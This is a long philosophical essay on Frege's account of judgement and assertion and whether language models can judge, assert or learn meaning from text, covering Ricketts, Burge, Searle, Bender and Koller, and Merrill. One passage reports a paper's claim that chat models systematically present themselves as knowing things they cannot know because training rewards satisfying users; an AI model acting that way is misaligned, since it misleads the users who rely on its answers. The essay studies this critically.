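Burge (1992), in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, argues that Frege meant what he wrote about thoughts and was a platonist, someone who holds that some things exist outside space and time and do not depend on minds, language or any human practice. Burge regards philosophers who ground such things in linguistic practice as covert idealists. Frege called thoughts "absolutely independent of our thinking" and wrote that three would be prime whether we were awake or asleep, alive or dead. He compared a thought to a pencil, which exists whether or not anyone picks it up, and to a planet that affected other planets before anyone saw it. He never suggested that pencils or planets depend on us. Burge considers it poor historical method to attribute a large and controversial doctrine to someone who wrote for decades without clearly stating it.

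Burge also argues that Frege used the third realm to explain why practices such as logical inference and applied arithmetic succeed. If one truth follows from others, it always follows from them, so the laws of logic cannot contain conditions that hold only at some times. An astronomer can apply arithmetic to events in the distant past because arithmetical truths are timeless. If Frege's talk of the third realm only redescribed these practices, it is hard to see how the third realm could explain their success. Ricketts accepts that it does not, since he thinks that Frege's remarks about objectivity are not factual claims and were never meant to explain anything. Burge finds no sign that Frege distinguished factual from non-factual claims in this way.

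Rousse answers that we can read "third realm" as a metaphor, since Frege said that "grasp" is one. But Frege chose the pencil comparison because he thought the metaphor of grasping was apt. He could therefore admit that "grasp" is a metaphor and still mean literally that thoughts are independent of thinkers.

Joan Weiner suggested a better defence in a 1990 book. Frege had said that the North Sea would still exist if we had drawn its boundaries elsewhere and never recognised it as one thing. Weiner says that this need not be "a substantive metaphysical claim". On her reading, saying that unrecognised objects exist just means that people could formulate concepts under which exactly one object falls. A reader who follows her can accept every sentence that Burge quotes and dispute only what it means. Burge replies that she cites no text for her interpretation, and that Frege's claims about existence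 are not about language or about what people could formulate. He quotes Frege's remark that bringing an object under a concept only recognises a relation "that already existed beforehand".

Frege clearly held that thoughts don't depend on us, and Weiner's approach at least shows that a deflationary reader can agree. Such a reader can explain this independence as the familiar fact that a claim doesn't become true because somebody makes it. But as an account of what Frege believed, Burge's reading needs fewer unstated qualifications.

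Burge also rejects Ricketts's description of the opposing view. He thinks that logic and ontology are "mutually entangled" in Frege, so his platonist does not claim to understand existence before understanding judgement and truth. In his view, people discover logic by reflecting on how they judge and infer, but logic is not about those activities, just as astronomy is not about telescopes. If so, Frege could start from judgement as a method and still believe in a third realm. In setting out this platonism, Burge says little about what a thinker must be able to do. On his account, Frege credited our knowledge of logic to reason and had little to add to what earlier rationalists had said about it.

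### Does the act explain the content?

Tolley (2011), in *Frege's Elucidatory Holism*, challenges Ricketts's order of explanation without relying on platonism. He describes two influential readings of Frege. Dummett holds that Frege starts with content and truth and uses them to explain judging and asserting. Ricketts and Robert Brandom hold that Frege starts with the acts of judging and asserting. Brandom attributes this order only to Frege's work before about 1890, in which he thinks Frege tried to explain what people assert by what they do in asserting it. Ricketts attributes the order to Frege's whole career.

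Tolley's evidence comes from the logical notation Frege set out in 1879 and again in 1893. Both versions have primitive signs for contents and for acts such as judgement. Frege thought that nobody can define a primitive sign, because its sense has no simpler parts. A writer can only give hints and rely on the reader's goodwill, a process Frege called elucidation. So he could not have defined either content or judgement in terms of the other.

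Ricketts might respond that he never claimed Frege offered a definition, and that one notion can still come first in a looser sense. Tolley says that Frege's elucidations rule this out too, since they are circular. For example, Frege describes judgement as acknowledging the truth of a thought. This explains judgement by means of truth and thoughts, while Ricketts wants to explain thoughts by means of judgement.

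*That which ‘is true’ must already contain the verb* goes further and argues that content comes first for Frege. He considered it an advance that his logic separated the act of judgement from its subject matter. Wittgenstein, not Frege, held that a content is fundamentally something to be judged, in the *Tractatus*. Ricketts can point out that Frege denied that people form concepts before they judge. But this places judgement only before concepts, which are parts of what people judge, and not before whole thoughts.

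The contrast between asserting and venting raises the same difficulty. Ann and Ben contradict each other because of what each says about the bridge. Someone who didn't know what either remark meant could hear that both were assertions, but couldn't tell whether they conflicted. Recognising a contradiction therefore requires some grasp of the contents, and the practice of asserting cannot explain content without already assuming that grasp. Tolley's view, on which we come to understand act and content together, seems the most defensible of the three. It still allows Ricketts to make the substantial claim that we cannot credit someone with grasping thoughts if she has no part in judging, contradicting and inferring.

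### What the account requires of a thinker

Neither Frege nor Ricketts listed requirements for grasping thoughts, so the five conditions below are a reconstruction from Ricketts's account and the texts he and his critics discuss. For a deflationary reader, meeting the conditions is all that grasping a thought involves. A platonist could treat meeting them as evidence that someone stands in the right relation to a thought that exists independently of them. None of the conditions mentions neurons or sense organs, so they do not exclude machines by definition.

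- **Telling assertion from venting.** A thinker treats "The soup is cold" as something that could be wrong, and a groan as something that couldn't. She applies this to her own words as well. If she says things without any regard for whether they are correct, she is only mouthing them.

- **Recognising agreement and contradiction.** She can tell that Ann and Ben cannot both be right about the bridge, and that a third person who calls it dangerous agrees with Ben. She also notices when she contradicts something she said earlier. As *Wittgenstein and Frege on Negation and Denial* explains, Frege held that to deny a claim is to assert its negation, so denial calls for the same regard for truth as any other assertion.

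- **Keeping hold of a thought across wordings.** She recognises the same claim in "Es regnet" and "It is raining" when both speakers are talking about the same place and time. She also recognises that two people who say "I am hungry" have used the same words to make different claims.

- **Drawing inferences.** Frege defined inferring as judging something because one is conscious of other truths that justify it. Writing one sentence after another is not enough, even if the second follows from the first, because the first has to be her reason for accepting the second. Inference also plays a part in considering what she doesn't believe. Shieh discusses a 1985 paper in which Ricketts says that to entertain the falsity of a claim is to draw inferences from its negation. She may reason badly and still meet this condition. Shieh argues that even beings who rejected a law of logic would be inferring,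 although they would do it wrongly.

- **Advancing from entertaining a thought to acknowledging its truth.** She can wonder whether the bridge is safe, inspect the bolts, and conclude that it is. She need not judge every thought she grasps, but if we understand thoughts through judgement, a being that never judged anything would not be grasping thoughts at all, and its questions would only look like questions. An occasional false conclusion does not disqualify her. On Shieh's account she must be trying to recognise what is so, and on the self-consciousness view she must also take herself to have succeeded.

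## Can a language model judge or assert?

If Ricketts is right, someone who grasps thoughts can distinguish asserting something from venting a feeling, and can move from wondering whether something is so to acknowledging that it is. Both abilities matter when a language model answers a question, because the answer looks like an assertion and seems to express a judgement. Ricketts was writing about Frege, so applying these two conditions to a language model extends his account to a case it was not written for. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) also draws on Frege, but its topic is the semantics of words and sentences.

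### Frege's actor and the base model

Frege held that an actor can use the form of a statement without asserting anything. In 1892 he wrote that when an actor says "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true" on stage, the line expresses only the thought that 5 is a prime number. In "The Thought" he compared assertion on stage to stage thunder, which is not real thunder. The actor need not be venting a feeling either, since an actor playing a dying soldier can groan without being in pain. Acting therefore differs from both asserting and venting, and can imitate either.

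A base model resembles the actor because its training treats assertions, fiction and quotations alike as text to continue. Suppose it has to continue "The moon is made of". In a passage that reads like an astronomy textbook, "rock" is a likely next word, while in a nursery story it may be "cheese". The loss function scores both predictions in the same way, as it does the prediction of a witness's lie in a court transcript. It doesn't record whether an author put a sentence forward as true.

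The model can still be sensitive to force. To predict well, it has to pick up the signs that distinguish a textbook from a story. People often reply "No, it hasn't" to "The last train has gone" and almost never to "Ouch!", so training also favours treating claims and groans differently. A base model might therefore meet the part of Ricketts's condition that concerns other people's words, but the condition also covers a thinker's own words. A base model isn't making a claim about the moon when it continues the textbook with "rock", just as it isn't when it continues the story with "cheese".

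*Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on Moore's paradox in language models, formally describes the role of standards that govern what a speaker may say. It models a speaker, Robin, with a table of values A(s, u). Robin has some chance of uttering sentence u in situation s exactly when A(s, u) = 1. In the simplest version, A(s, u) is the truth-value of u in s, so Robin says only what is true. When Robin is reading aloud, however, what Robin may say depends on the norm for reading aloud, and A can be 1 for a false sentence. The same is true of quoting, reciting and acting a part. For a base model, A would depend on how well a sentence fits the preceding text, whether or not it is true.

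The comparison with the actor credits the base model with too much in one respect. An actor understands her lines, and offstage she can tell a friend that the theatre is on fire and mean it. Pretending to assert seems to require knowing what it would be to assert in earnest. A base model never asserts in earnest, so it is better to say that its output has no force of its own than that the model is pretending.

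### What chat training changes

Chat training adds a standard that prediction lacks. When people rank a model's answers to "What is the capital of Chad?", a true answer should rank above a false one, even if both would look natural on a web page. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots assert. First, such training can give their output the function of informing people. Second, chatbots seem to switch between answering, asking, warning, quoting and pretending, and these switches look like changes of force. Researchers who worry about "hallucinations" already rely on such differences, because a false sentence troubles them in an answer but not in a short story the user requested. Third, advanced chatbots behave much as people do after asserting something. They defend what they have said, explain their reasons and often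 withdraw a claim that turns out to be unsupported.

A chat model can use these outward signs to tell asserting from venting. Whether it has any feelings to vent doesn't matter here, because Ricketts's condition requires only that a thinker distinguish the two acts, and a person who had never felt pain could still distinguish them.

Chat training may only make the model play one character more consistently. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as role-playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions may say "I've thought of something" and answer the questions consistently. But if the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits its earlier replies equally well. The model had not chosen an object at the start, as a person would have, so its opening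 statement was only what a player would say.

The example is convincing for what a chatbot says about its own hidden choices, although a model that writes out its reasoning before replying could record an object there and keep to it. It does little to show that a chatbot is also just reciting a line when it writes "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad". A good model gives that answer every time, and its training has favoured correct answers. People can also assert things while playing a role, as a press officer does when briefing reporters, perhaps with no personal interest in the matter. Frege's actor fails to assert because she isn't speaking seriously, not because she is playing a part. Defenders of the role-play view therefore need a further reason to think that nothing a chatbot writes is serious.

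Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes the fictionalist view that it is the user who pretends instead. He adds that we can still learn about the world from this game of make-believe, somewhat as we learn from scientific instruments. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. A chatbot, unlike a calculator, can defend one claim, withdraw another and present a third as fiction, and this does seem relevant.

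### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a system must meet two requirements to be capable of assertion. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement, since their outputs may be supposed only to be probable. Models fine-tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may meet it.

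*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) makes the related claim about reference that training on people's preferences can establish functions that involve the world, and that in limited domains prediction alone may select for internal states with content about the world. If so, base and chat models differ less sharply than Butlin and Viebahn's verdicts suggest. But a state inside the network could have the function of tracking a fact even if the model's output did not have the function of stating it.

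Butlin and Viebahn conclude that even the fine-tuned models fail the second requirement. As Williams and Bayne explain, a speaker can be sanctioned only if hearers keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for her. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make some models sensitive to such assessments. But losing credibility can be bad only for something with interests. According to Butlin and Viebahn, a system probably has interests only if it is conscious or cares about itself or its surroundings, and there is little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

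Butlin and Viebahn support the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, yet it would be odd to say that it asserts the temperature. This shows that sensitivity to complaints is not enough for assertion, but the thermometer's lack of interests may not be the reason it fails to assert. It also cannot give a reason for its reading or draw a conclusion from it, while a chatbot at least appears to do both. A reader of Ricketts could say that what matters is a regard for correctness, not a stake in being believed. A witness who testifies on her deathbed has little to lose by losing credibility, but she still makes assertions. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she is the kind of speaker others can generally sanction. Being open to sanction may be a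 fair condition for taking part in a social practice, but that doesn't show that something outside the practice cannot judge.

Some philosophers suggest that a chatbot speaks on behalf of someone else who does the asserting. Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to the words of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour and so makes the request through her. Williams and Bayne answer that a typical conversation with a chatbot has no one in the father's position, because no human being is directly involved in producing its sentences. The proposal works better for a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for all of them. Butlin and Viebahn distinguish a proxy who reads out a script, and asserts nothing herself, from one who has the freedom to speak for someone. The second proxy makes assertions about what that person believes,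 so she needs the same capacities as any other speaker. Since a chatbot composes its own sentences, it looks more like the second proxy, so speaking for someone else would not settle whether it can assert.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) instead treats chatbots as speakers that assert badly. A model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar presents itself as in a position to know, and leads the user to rely on it. The paper claims that chat models do this systematically because their training rewards them for satisfying users. But a model can break a norm of assertion only if the norm applies to it, and Butlin and Viebahn argue that it doesn't. The example also depends on the missing calendar. A model that can look up the meeting has a justification for its answer, so the fault lies in particular answers and systems, not in every assertion a chat model might make.

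Williams and Bayne prefer an intermediate position, on which chatbots and toddlers are both "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" may not understand everything that assertion requires, yet she seems to be doing something similar to what her older siblings do when they say they went to the zoo. It would be arbitrary to choose a day on which she starts asserting. Chatbots have a different mixture of abilities. They follow the norms of assertion better than toddlers do, for example, though toddlers may be closer to asserting overall. Green and Michel had rejected this sort of view because they think speech acts don't come in degrees. The toddler example makes their position look too strict. But it seems natural to count her first attempts as a form of assertion partly because we know what her abilities will develop into, and nothing comparable supports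 counting a chatbot's output that way.

### Does assertion require respect for the listener?

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues from moral psychology that present-day language models cannot assert. On his account, a speaker can assert only if she can pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, by cooperating with the listener. Cooperative speech requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the listener's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. Almotahari holds that language models are incapable of this respect, and therefore of cooperative speech and assertion.

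To show that models lack respect, Almotahari considers what we owe them. Suppose a woman asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help, then cuts off his answer by saying she was just curious. She treats him badly, because starting a conversation resembles entering a contract. But a user who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari reasons that if the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, fairness would require the user to respect it in return. Since the user owes it no respect, he concludes that the chatbot lacks discursive respect. He suggests that we owe models no respect because they are not vulnerable to the harm that disrespect can do to a person, such as making her feel small.

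A defender of chatbot assertion can reject this inference. A system might be disposed to take the user's goal into account and act on it even if nothing could be good or bad for the system, in which case closing the tab would wrong nobody. Almotahari anticipates a similar objection and replies that a state which created no obligation would not have the significance of respect. But in his argument, respect both explains why a listener can rely on a speaker's word and gives the speaker a claim on the listener. A disposition to get things right for the user could explain why the user can rely on the system's word, even if it gave the system no claim on the user.

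Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for a distinctively cooperative way of passing on knowledge. He accepts that very young children often make assertions in the everyday sense but says they do not make them in his sense. Frege's notion is closer to the everyday one. If a four-year-old says the biscuits have gone and her brother says they haven't, they contradict each other, whether or not they are being cooperative.

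Almotahari's paper ends with an argument closer to Frege's concerns, which relies on Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and non-wins, but didn't know that players try to win, would not understand what winning is. Similarly, understanding truth requires knowing that speakers aim to assert only truths. This is close to Ricketts's view that a person with no regard for correctness is only mouthing words. Almotahari concludes that models do not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, because they cannot regulate what they say out of respect for listeners.

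The chess comparison counts against this last step. A chess program chooses its moves by whether they lead to a win, without needing to respect its opponent. If playing to win does not require respect, saying only what is true may not require it either. We can still deny that the program understands winning, but its lack of respect for its opponent would be a strange reason to do so.

### Commitments and entitlements

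For Frege, to assert something is to make a judgement known, so a model that cannot judge cannot assert, whatever we decide about sanctions and respect. Van der Schaar quotes a draft letter in which Frege calls judging "certainly an inner mental process", though he adds that whether something is true does not depend on who judges it. A correct answer alone does not show that such a process has taken place. Suppose a user asks a reasoning model whether 221 is prime. The model may write down the question, try 13, note that 13 × 17 = 221 and conclude that 221 is not prime. The text follows Frege's order of grasping a thought, investigating it and reaching a verdict. But for Frege, this is an inference only if the multiplication is the thinker's reason for her conclusion, and a model's written steps do not always explain its answer.

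Robert Brandom, whose approach to Frege is grouped by Tolley with Ricketts's, describes judging and asserting by their place in a social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), to assert something is to undertake a commitment. If Ann says a bridge is safe, she commits herself to what follows from that, such as that Ben can walk across it, and she is not allowed to add that it is about to collapse. If Ben challenges her, she has to show that she is entitled to the claim, perhaps by citing an inspection. If he accepts it, he can repeat it to others and refer their challenges back to her. Speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score in a game. A parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things is not taking part in this practice, because it cannot tell that being red rules out being green.

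Unlike this parrot, a text-only model has never seen anything red but handles the inferences well. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, considers a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris". The answer supports "Paris is in France" and excludes "Lyon is the capital", and the model revises it when a user offers a correction. Leighton concludes that models really participate in linguistic practice. In his terms, they are responsive to its norms but do not own them. A speaker who owns the norms treats her claims as commitments for which others can hold her accountable.

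Changing an answer when corrected is ambiguous evidence even of responsiveness. A model that gives up the answer "Paris" whenever a user types "Are you sure?" is responding to disapproval, whereas one that gives it up only when someone offers a good reason is responding to whether it is still entitled to that answer.

A commitment also needs someone or something to own it. Suppose a chatbot says in one conversation that a bridge is safe and in another that it isn't. The same network may produce both answers, but in each conversation it has no access to the other. A person who had said both things would have contradicted herself, and Ricketts's account requires a thinker to notice that. It is unclear whether the network has contradicted itself or whether there are two speakers who disagree. A product that stores notes from earlier conversations and consults them would have a better claim to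 be a single speaker than the network alone.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI systems have great powers of calculation, which he called reckoning, but lack judgement. *The Human and the Mechanical* (Giannakidou and Mari, 2024) quotes his description of judgement as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Frege required much less. A child who works out that 5 + 7 = 12 judges in his sense because she acknowledges a truth, and she needs no commitment beyond getting the sum right. A model could therefore lack judgement in Smith's sense and still judge in Frege's.

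Giannakidou and Mari argue more narrowly that ChatGPT can only mimic the judgement needed to assert something. They hold that a person making an assertion must form a "veridicality judgement", an assessment of whether it is true, based on evidence about the world and on her own preferences and private beliefs. When she says "John must be at home" or "I hope that John is at home", instead of simply "John is at home", she reveals something of her own position to her listener. They argue that ChatGPT has neither evidence about the world nor preferences and beliefs of its own on which to base such a judgement.

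Their claim about evidence is harder to defend for current systems that can examine a photograph of John's driveway or look up whether his train has arrived. Their broader conclusion depends heavily on Aristotle's view that only human beings have *logos*, the capacity for both language and reason. They infer that a machine lacks *logos* by definition because it is inanimate, but anyone who doubts that conclusion will also doubt the definition.

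### Must a judge be self-conscious?

On one reading of Frege, a person who judges also understands herself to be recognising a truth. Kant had made a related claim, that a thinker's representations must belong together in a single consciousness, so that "I think" can accompany them all. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi argues that a language model generates text by combining representations into a coherent whole, an activity she calls synthesis, after Kant. This whole has the unity of a structure that refers to itself, not of a conscious subject that reflects. She believes Kant's theory allows this because his subject of thought is a logical condition of experience and need not be a person. She does not attribute self-awareness to models and reserves judgement on whether they understand.

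Fazi also holds that a model builds its own world from its representations and does not refer to ours. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that talk of a separate world makes sense. He argues that calling a model's output a hallucination already assumes that its words are about the world we share with the model. Fazi replies that such errors exist only for human readers, and that for the model an output is true insofar as it coheres with the model's own encodings.

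If Fazi is right about this, it is hard to see how a model could judge anything. Suppose two models with different encodings write "The strawberry is ripe" and "The strawberry is not ripe". If each sentence only has to cohere with the encodings of the model that wrote it to be true, both can be true, and they do not contradict each other. Fazi cites Frege among the philosophers who opposed reducing logic to psychology, but a truth that belongs to one model closely resembles the private ideas he contrasted with thoughts.

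Denson's shared world makes contradiction possible again. He is less helpful about who would judge, because he suspects that Fazi's unity brings back Kant's "I think" and wants a synthesis that comes before any subject. In his example, taken from Husserl, someone walks around a tree, and her different views of it come together before she reflects on what she is seeing. Such a process might connect a model's words with the tree, but it would not amount to accepting one claim about the tree and rejecting another.

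How much this matters depends on how much self-consciousness judgement needs. On Shieh's view, a thinker must aim at recognising what is so, and a system without a self might do that if its training had organised it around getting answers right. On the stronger reading, a model that concludes that 221 is not prime judges this only if it also takes itself to have recognised a truth. Writing "I am certain of this" would not show that it does, since an actor can say the same words on stage without meaning them.

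## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

In Frege's time, some mathematicians thought arithmetic could do without meaning. Eduard Heine held that numbers simply are certain written signs. Johannes Thomae compared arithmetic to chess, a game whose pieces have no content beyond what the rules let a player do with them. Frege answered both in the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic), part of which appears in English in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1960). His answer bears on language models because they learn how signs combine without anyone telling them what the signs stand for.

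### Arithmetic as a game with signs

Thomae liked the comparison with chess because it removed the need to prove that certain numbers exist. A player who introduces a new chess piece only has to lay down rules for it. Frege granted that we could treat even his own logic this way. We could give someone its basic formulas and definitions as starting positions, teach him the permitted moves, and ask him to derive theorem 71 of the first volume. He might find the same proof that Frege found without knowing what the signs meant. He would have to work hard, as people do over chess problems, but none of his moves would be an inference. Frege also expected that refusing to interpret the signs would make the task much harder.

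Frege's main objection is that people apply arithmetic. Nobody can apply a chess position to the world, because it expresses no thought, whereas a physicist can use an equation to learn something about masses or time intervals. For Frege, arithmetic is a science rather than a game only because people can apply it. If mathematicians attached no sense to their formulas, a physicist who relied on the results would have at best an illusion of knowledge.

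Thomae had suggested that the rules give the signs a kind of content, and Frege rejected this too. The rules of chess are about the black king, but they don't make it stand for something the way "Sirius" stands for a star. In Thomae's game, any other figures could replace the numerals.

People apply what language models write, for instance when they run a program that a model wrote. By Frege's argument, such text must express thoughts, but the thoughts needn't be the model's. Theorem 71 expresses a thought even when the ignorant player derives it, because Frege gave the signs their senses and chose rules that lead only from truths to truths. A model learns its patterns of combining words from people who used those words to say something. Training doesn't guarantee that these patterns preserve truth, but their origin could explain why the output is often useful even if the model grasps none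 of it.

### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself in much the same position as Frege's player. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people say no, although the story doesn't include this. The program could give the same answer because it contained a "script" of general information about restaurants.

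Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with further rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the characters he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands. When he answers in Chinese, he has everything that a computer following the same rules would have, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

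The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if the right program were enough for understanding, there would be a program for Chinese that gave anything running it an understanding of Chinese. The second is that Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese. The conclusion is that no program is enough for understanding by itself.

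According to the "systems reply", understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols as well as Searle. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know that a certain character means hamburger. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too.

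This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him can. Jack Copeland doubts this because parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although we couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines people outside the room asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle or draw on his memories. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence either way. These objections show that the second premise is weaker than it looks, but not that anything in the room understands. Searle complains, with some justification, that the systems reply simply assumes that something does.

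Schank's group wrote their rules by hand, whereas a language model's parameters come from training. The difference doesn't matter to Searle. He considers a program that simulates every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagines a man running it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. He thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He would presumably think the same of a man who did a language model's matrix multiplications with pencil and paper.

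### Dictionaries, octopuses and parrots

Since Searle's argument applies to every program, we can't use it to judge whether text in particular is a poor thing to learn from. In 1990 Stevan Harnad, who has defended Searle against the systems reply, asked how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret it. He called this narrower question the symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Whenever she looks up a string of characters, she finds only more characters to look up.

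Harnad proposed grounding a basic set of symbols in the ability to recognise things through the senses. A system that can already recognise horses and stripes could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. On this view, a system can learn most of its vocabulary from text if its basic words are grounded in the senses.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case about language models in 2020. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, retell their thought experiment, in which two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows nothing of the world above the water, taps the cable and gets better at predicting each person's replies. In the original, the octopus eventually cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It can make small talk, but when a bear attacks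 the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful answer.

The bear example turned out to be a poor choice, because people have written a great deal about bears and weapons, and a chat model trained on that writing can give sensible advice. Bender and Koller's more durable claim is that the octopus would not know what the words are about even if its answers were good. If it came ashore and had to pick out a coconut, its skill in using the word "coconut" would not help.

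When Bender and her co-authors called language models stochastic parrots, they meant that a model strings together forms it has observed, according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. This is roughly right as a description of how a model produces its output. But Gomes and Shyam point out that it would not lead us to expect models to have internal structure that stands for concepts, through which changing one word affects how the model treats others related to it in meaning. Experiments are needed to determine whether models have such structure.

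Gomes and Shyam also reject the demand for direct contact with things. They argue that most of what anyone knows rests on earlier knowledge, and that text contains the knowledge people have gathered over centuries. A reader who has never been to Antarctica can indeed learn about it from books, but she can do so because she understands them. The octopus has to understand the messages before it can learn anything about coconuts from them, and the argument doesn't explain how it would begin to understand them.

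### What co-occurrence captures

Firth and Harris's distributional hypothesis is one explanation of how a learner might begin. Suppose we count how often each of three nouns occurs near each of three verbs in a small collection of text.

| | eats | sleeps | parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, which for counts like these runs from 0, when two words share no contexts, to 1, when they occur in the same contexts in the same proportions:

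cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For "cat" and "dog", the numerator is 8 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 0 × 0 = 102. The vectors have lengths √100 and √106, so the similarity is about 102 / 102.96, or 0.99. For "cat" and "car", the numerator is only 6 and the lengths are √100 and √82, which gives a similarity of about 0.07. The similarity of "dog" and "car" is about 0.05. We have grouped "cat" with "dog" and separated both from "car" using only nine numbers and no information about animals or vehicles.

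A community could talk as we do, except that it used "car" for cats, "cat" for cars, "parks" for eating and "eats" for parking. In its text, "car" would occur eight times with "parks", six times with "sleeps" and never with "eats". The similarity of "car" and "dog" would be 0.99, and that of "car" and "cat" would be 0.07. All three similarities would remain, with the labels exchanged. A learner who had only the text of one community could learn everything about how its words are related, but could not tell from the counts whether "car" stands for a pet or a vehicle. Frege said much the same of Thomae's numerals, which any other figures could replace.

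Modern models have far richer information than these counts, including word order and long stretches of context, but the exchange works for them too. If we consistently exchanged words throughout all the training text, its patterns would be exactly the same as before.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Many philosophers would reply that meaning consists mostly of the relations. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume without argument that reference is the key to meaning. We understand "justice", although there is no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", although there are none. We even understand "perpetual motion machine", which could not refer to anything. "Postage stamp" does refer to things, but a picture of typical stamps doesn't give its meaning. A country could make its stamps of glass or sell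 them only as electronic codes, and they would still be stamps because people paid for them and used them to have letters delivered.

On this view, the meaning of "postage stamp" comes mainly from its links with "payment", "letter" and "delivery", a pattern philosophers call a conceptual role. Similarly, the equation f = m · a defines none of its terms separately, but someone who knows how force, mass and acceleration are related has a meaningful thought, even if she can't say what mass ultimately is. If this view is right, we can't infer what a model means from its training goal or the type of data. We have to examine how its internal states are related to one another.

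Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can expect text to preserve conceptual roles because people used those roles to produce it. The text carries traces of the roles, just as the moon's movements carry traces of gravity. The two cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered the main geometry of colour space, so that the relations among its colour words resembled those among the colours. They don't claim that this is all there is to human meaning. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts but not others. In their view, further input enriches a concept that already means something, as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept of water.

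This is a good answer to the claim that a word without reference has no meaning, but it works less well for words like "cat", for which reference plainly matters. Frege's black king also has a rich role, defined by the rules of chess, but it doesn't stand for anything.

Piantadosi and Hill say, for example, that a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. But the relations among the symbols don't determine which one means AND, because every line of the truth tables stays correct if we exchange TRUE with FALSE and AND with OR everywhere. "TRUE AND FALSE is FALSE", for instance, becomes "FALSE OR TRUE is TRUE". We can tell the symbols apart once people use them to make judgements, since people accept what they take to be true and reject what they take to be false. A conceptual-role theorist can count this use as part of the role, but the theory then depends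 on what speakers do with their sentences, as Ricketts thought Frege's account did, and not only on how symbols are related.

### What can a learner recover in principle?

William Merrill and colleagues have tried to prove how much a learner could recover from text, given various assumptions about the people who produce it. In 2021 they considered a learner that must work out which expressions have the same value without seeing the values. It can rely only on assertions, which they assumed to be correct, such as a line in a computer program stating that two expressions are equal. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as numerals do, the learner can build representations that preserve sameness of value. But the value of a variable in a program changes with its context, and so does the reference of "I". For some languages with this feature, they proved that no computable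 procedure can build such representations.

Even the positive result is limited, because a learner could find out that "2 + 3" and "5" have the same value without finding out what that value is. The labels could therefore still be exchanged.

In 2022 Merrill and other colleagues studied entailment, the relation between two sentences when the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. They assumed that speakers try to be informative and avoid redundancy. Someone who has just said "Ann has two cats" would have little reason to add "Ann has a cat". If all writers behaved like this, the probability of one sentence following another would show which sentences entail which. A model that had learned those probabilities perfectly from text alone would therefore contain this information.

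When Merrill's group tested language models in 2024, it could detect entailment from the models' probabilities well above chance, but only by reversing the direction of the test that the 2022 theory predicted. The group suggested that the theory had underestimated how often people repeat themselves, especially when they explain something. So ordinary text does carry information about entailment, and models pick up some of it, but the 2022 proof assumes speakers who repeat themselves less than the people who wrote the training data.

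### Søgaard's five positions

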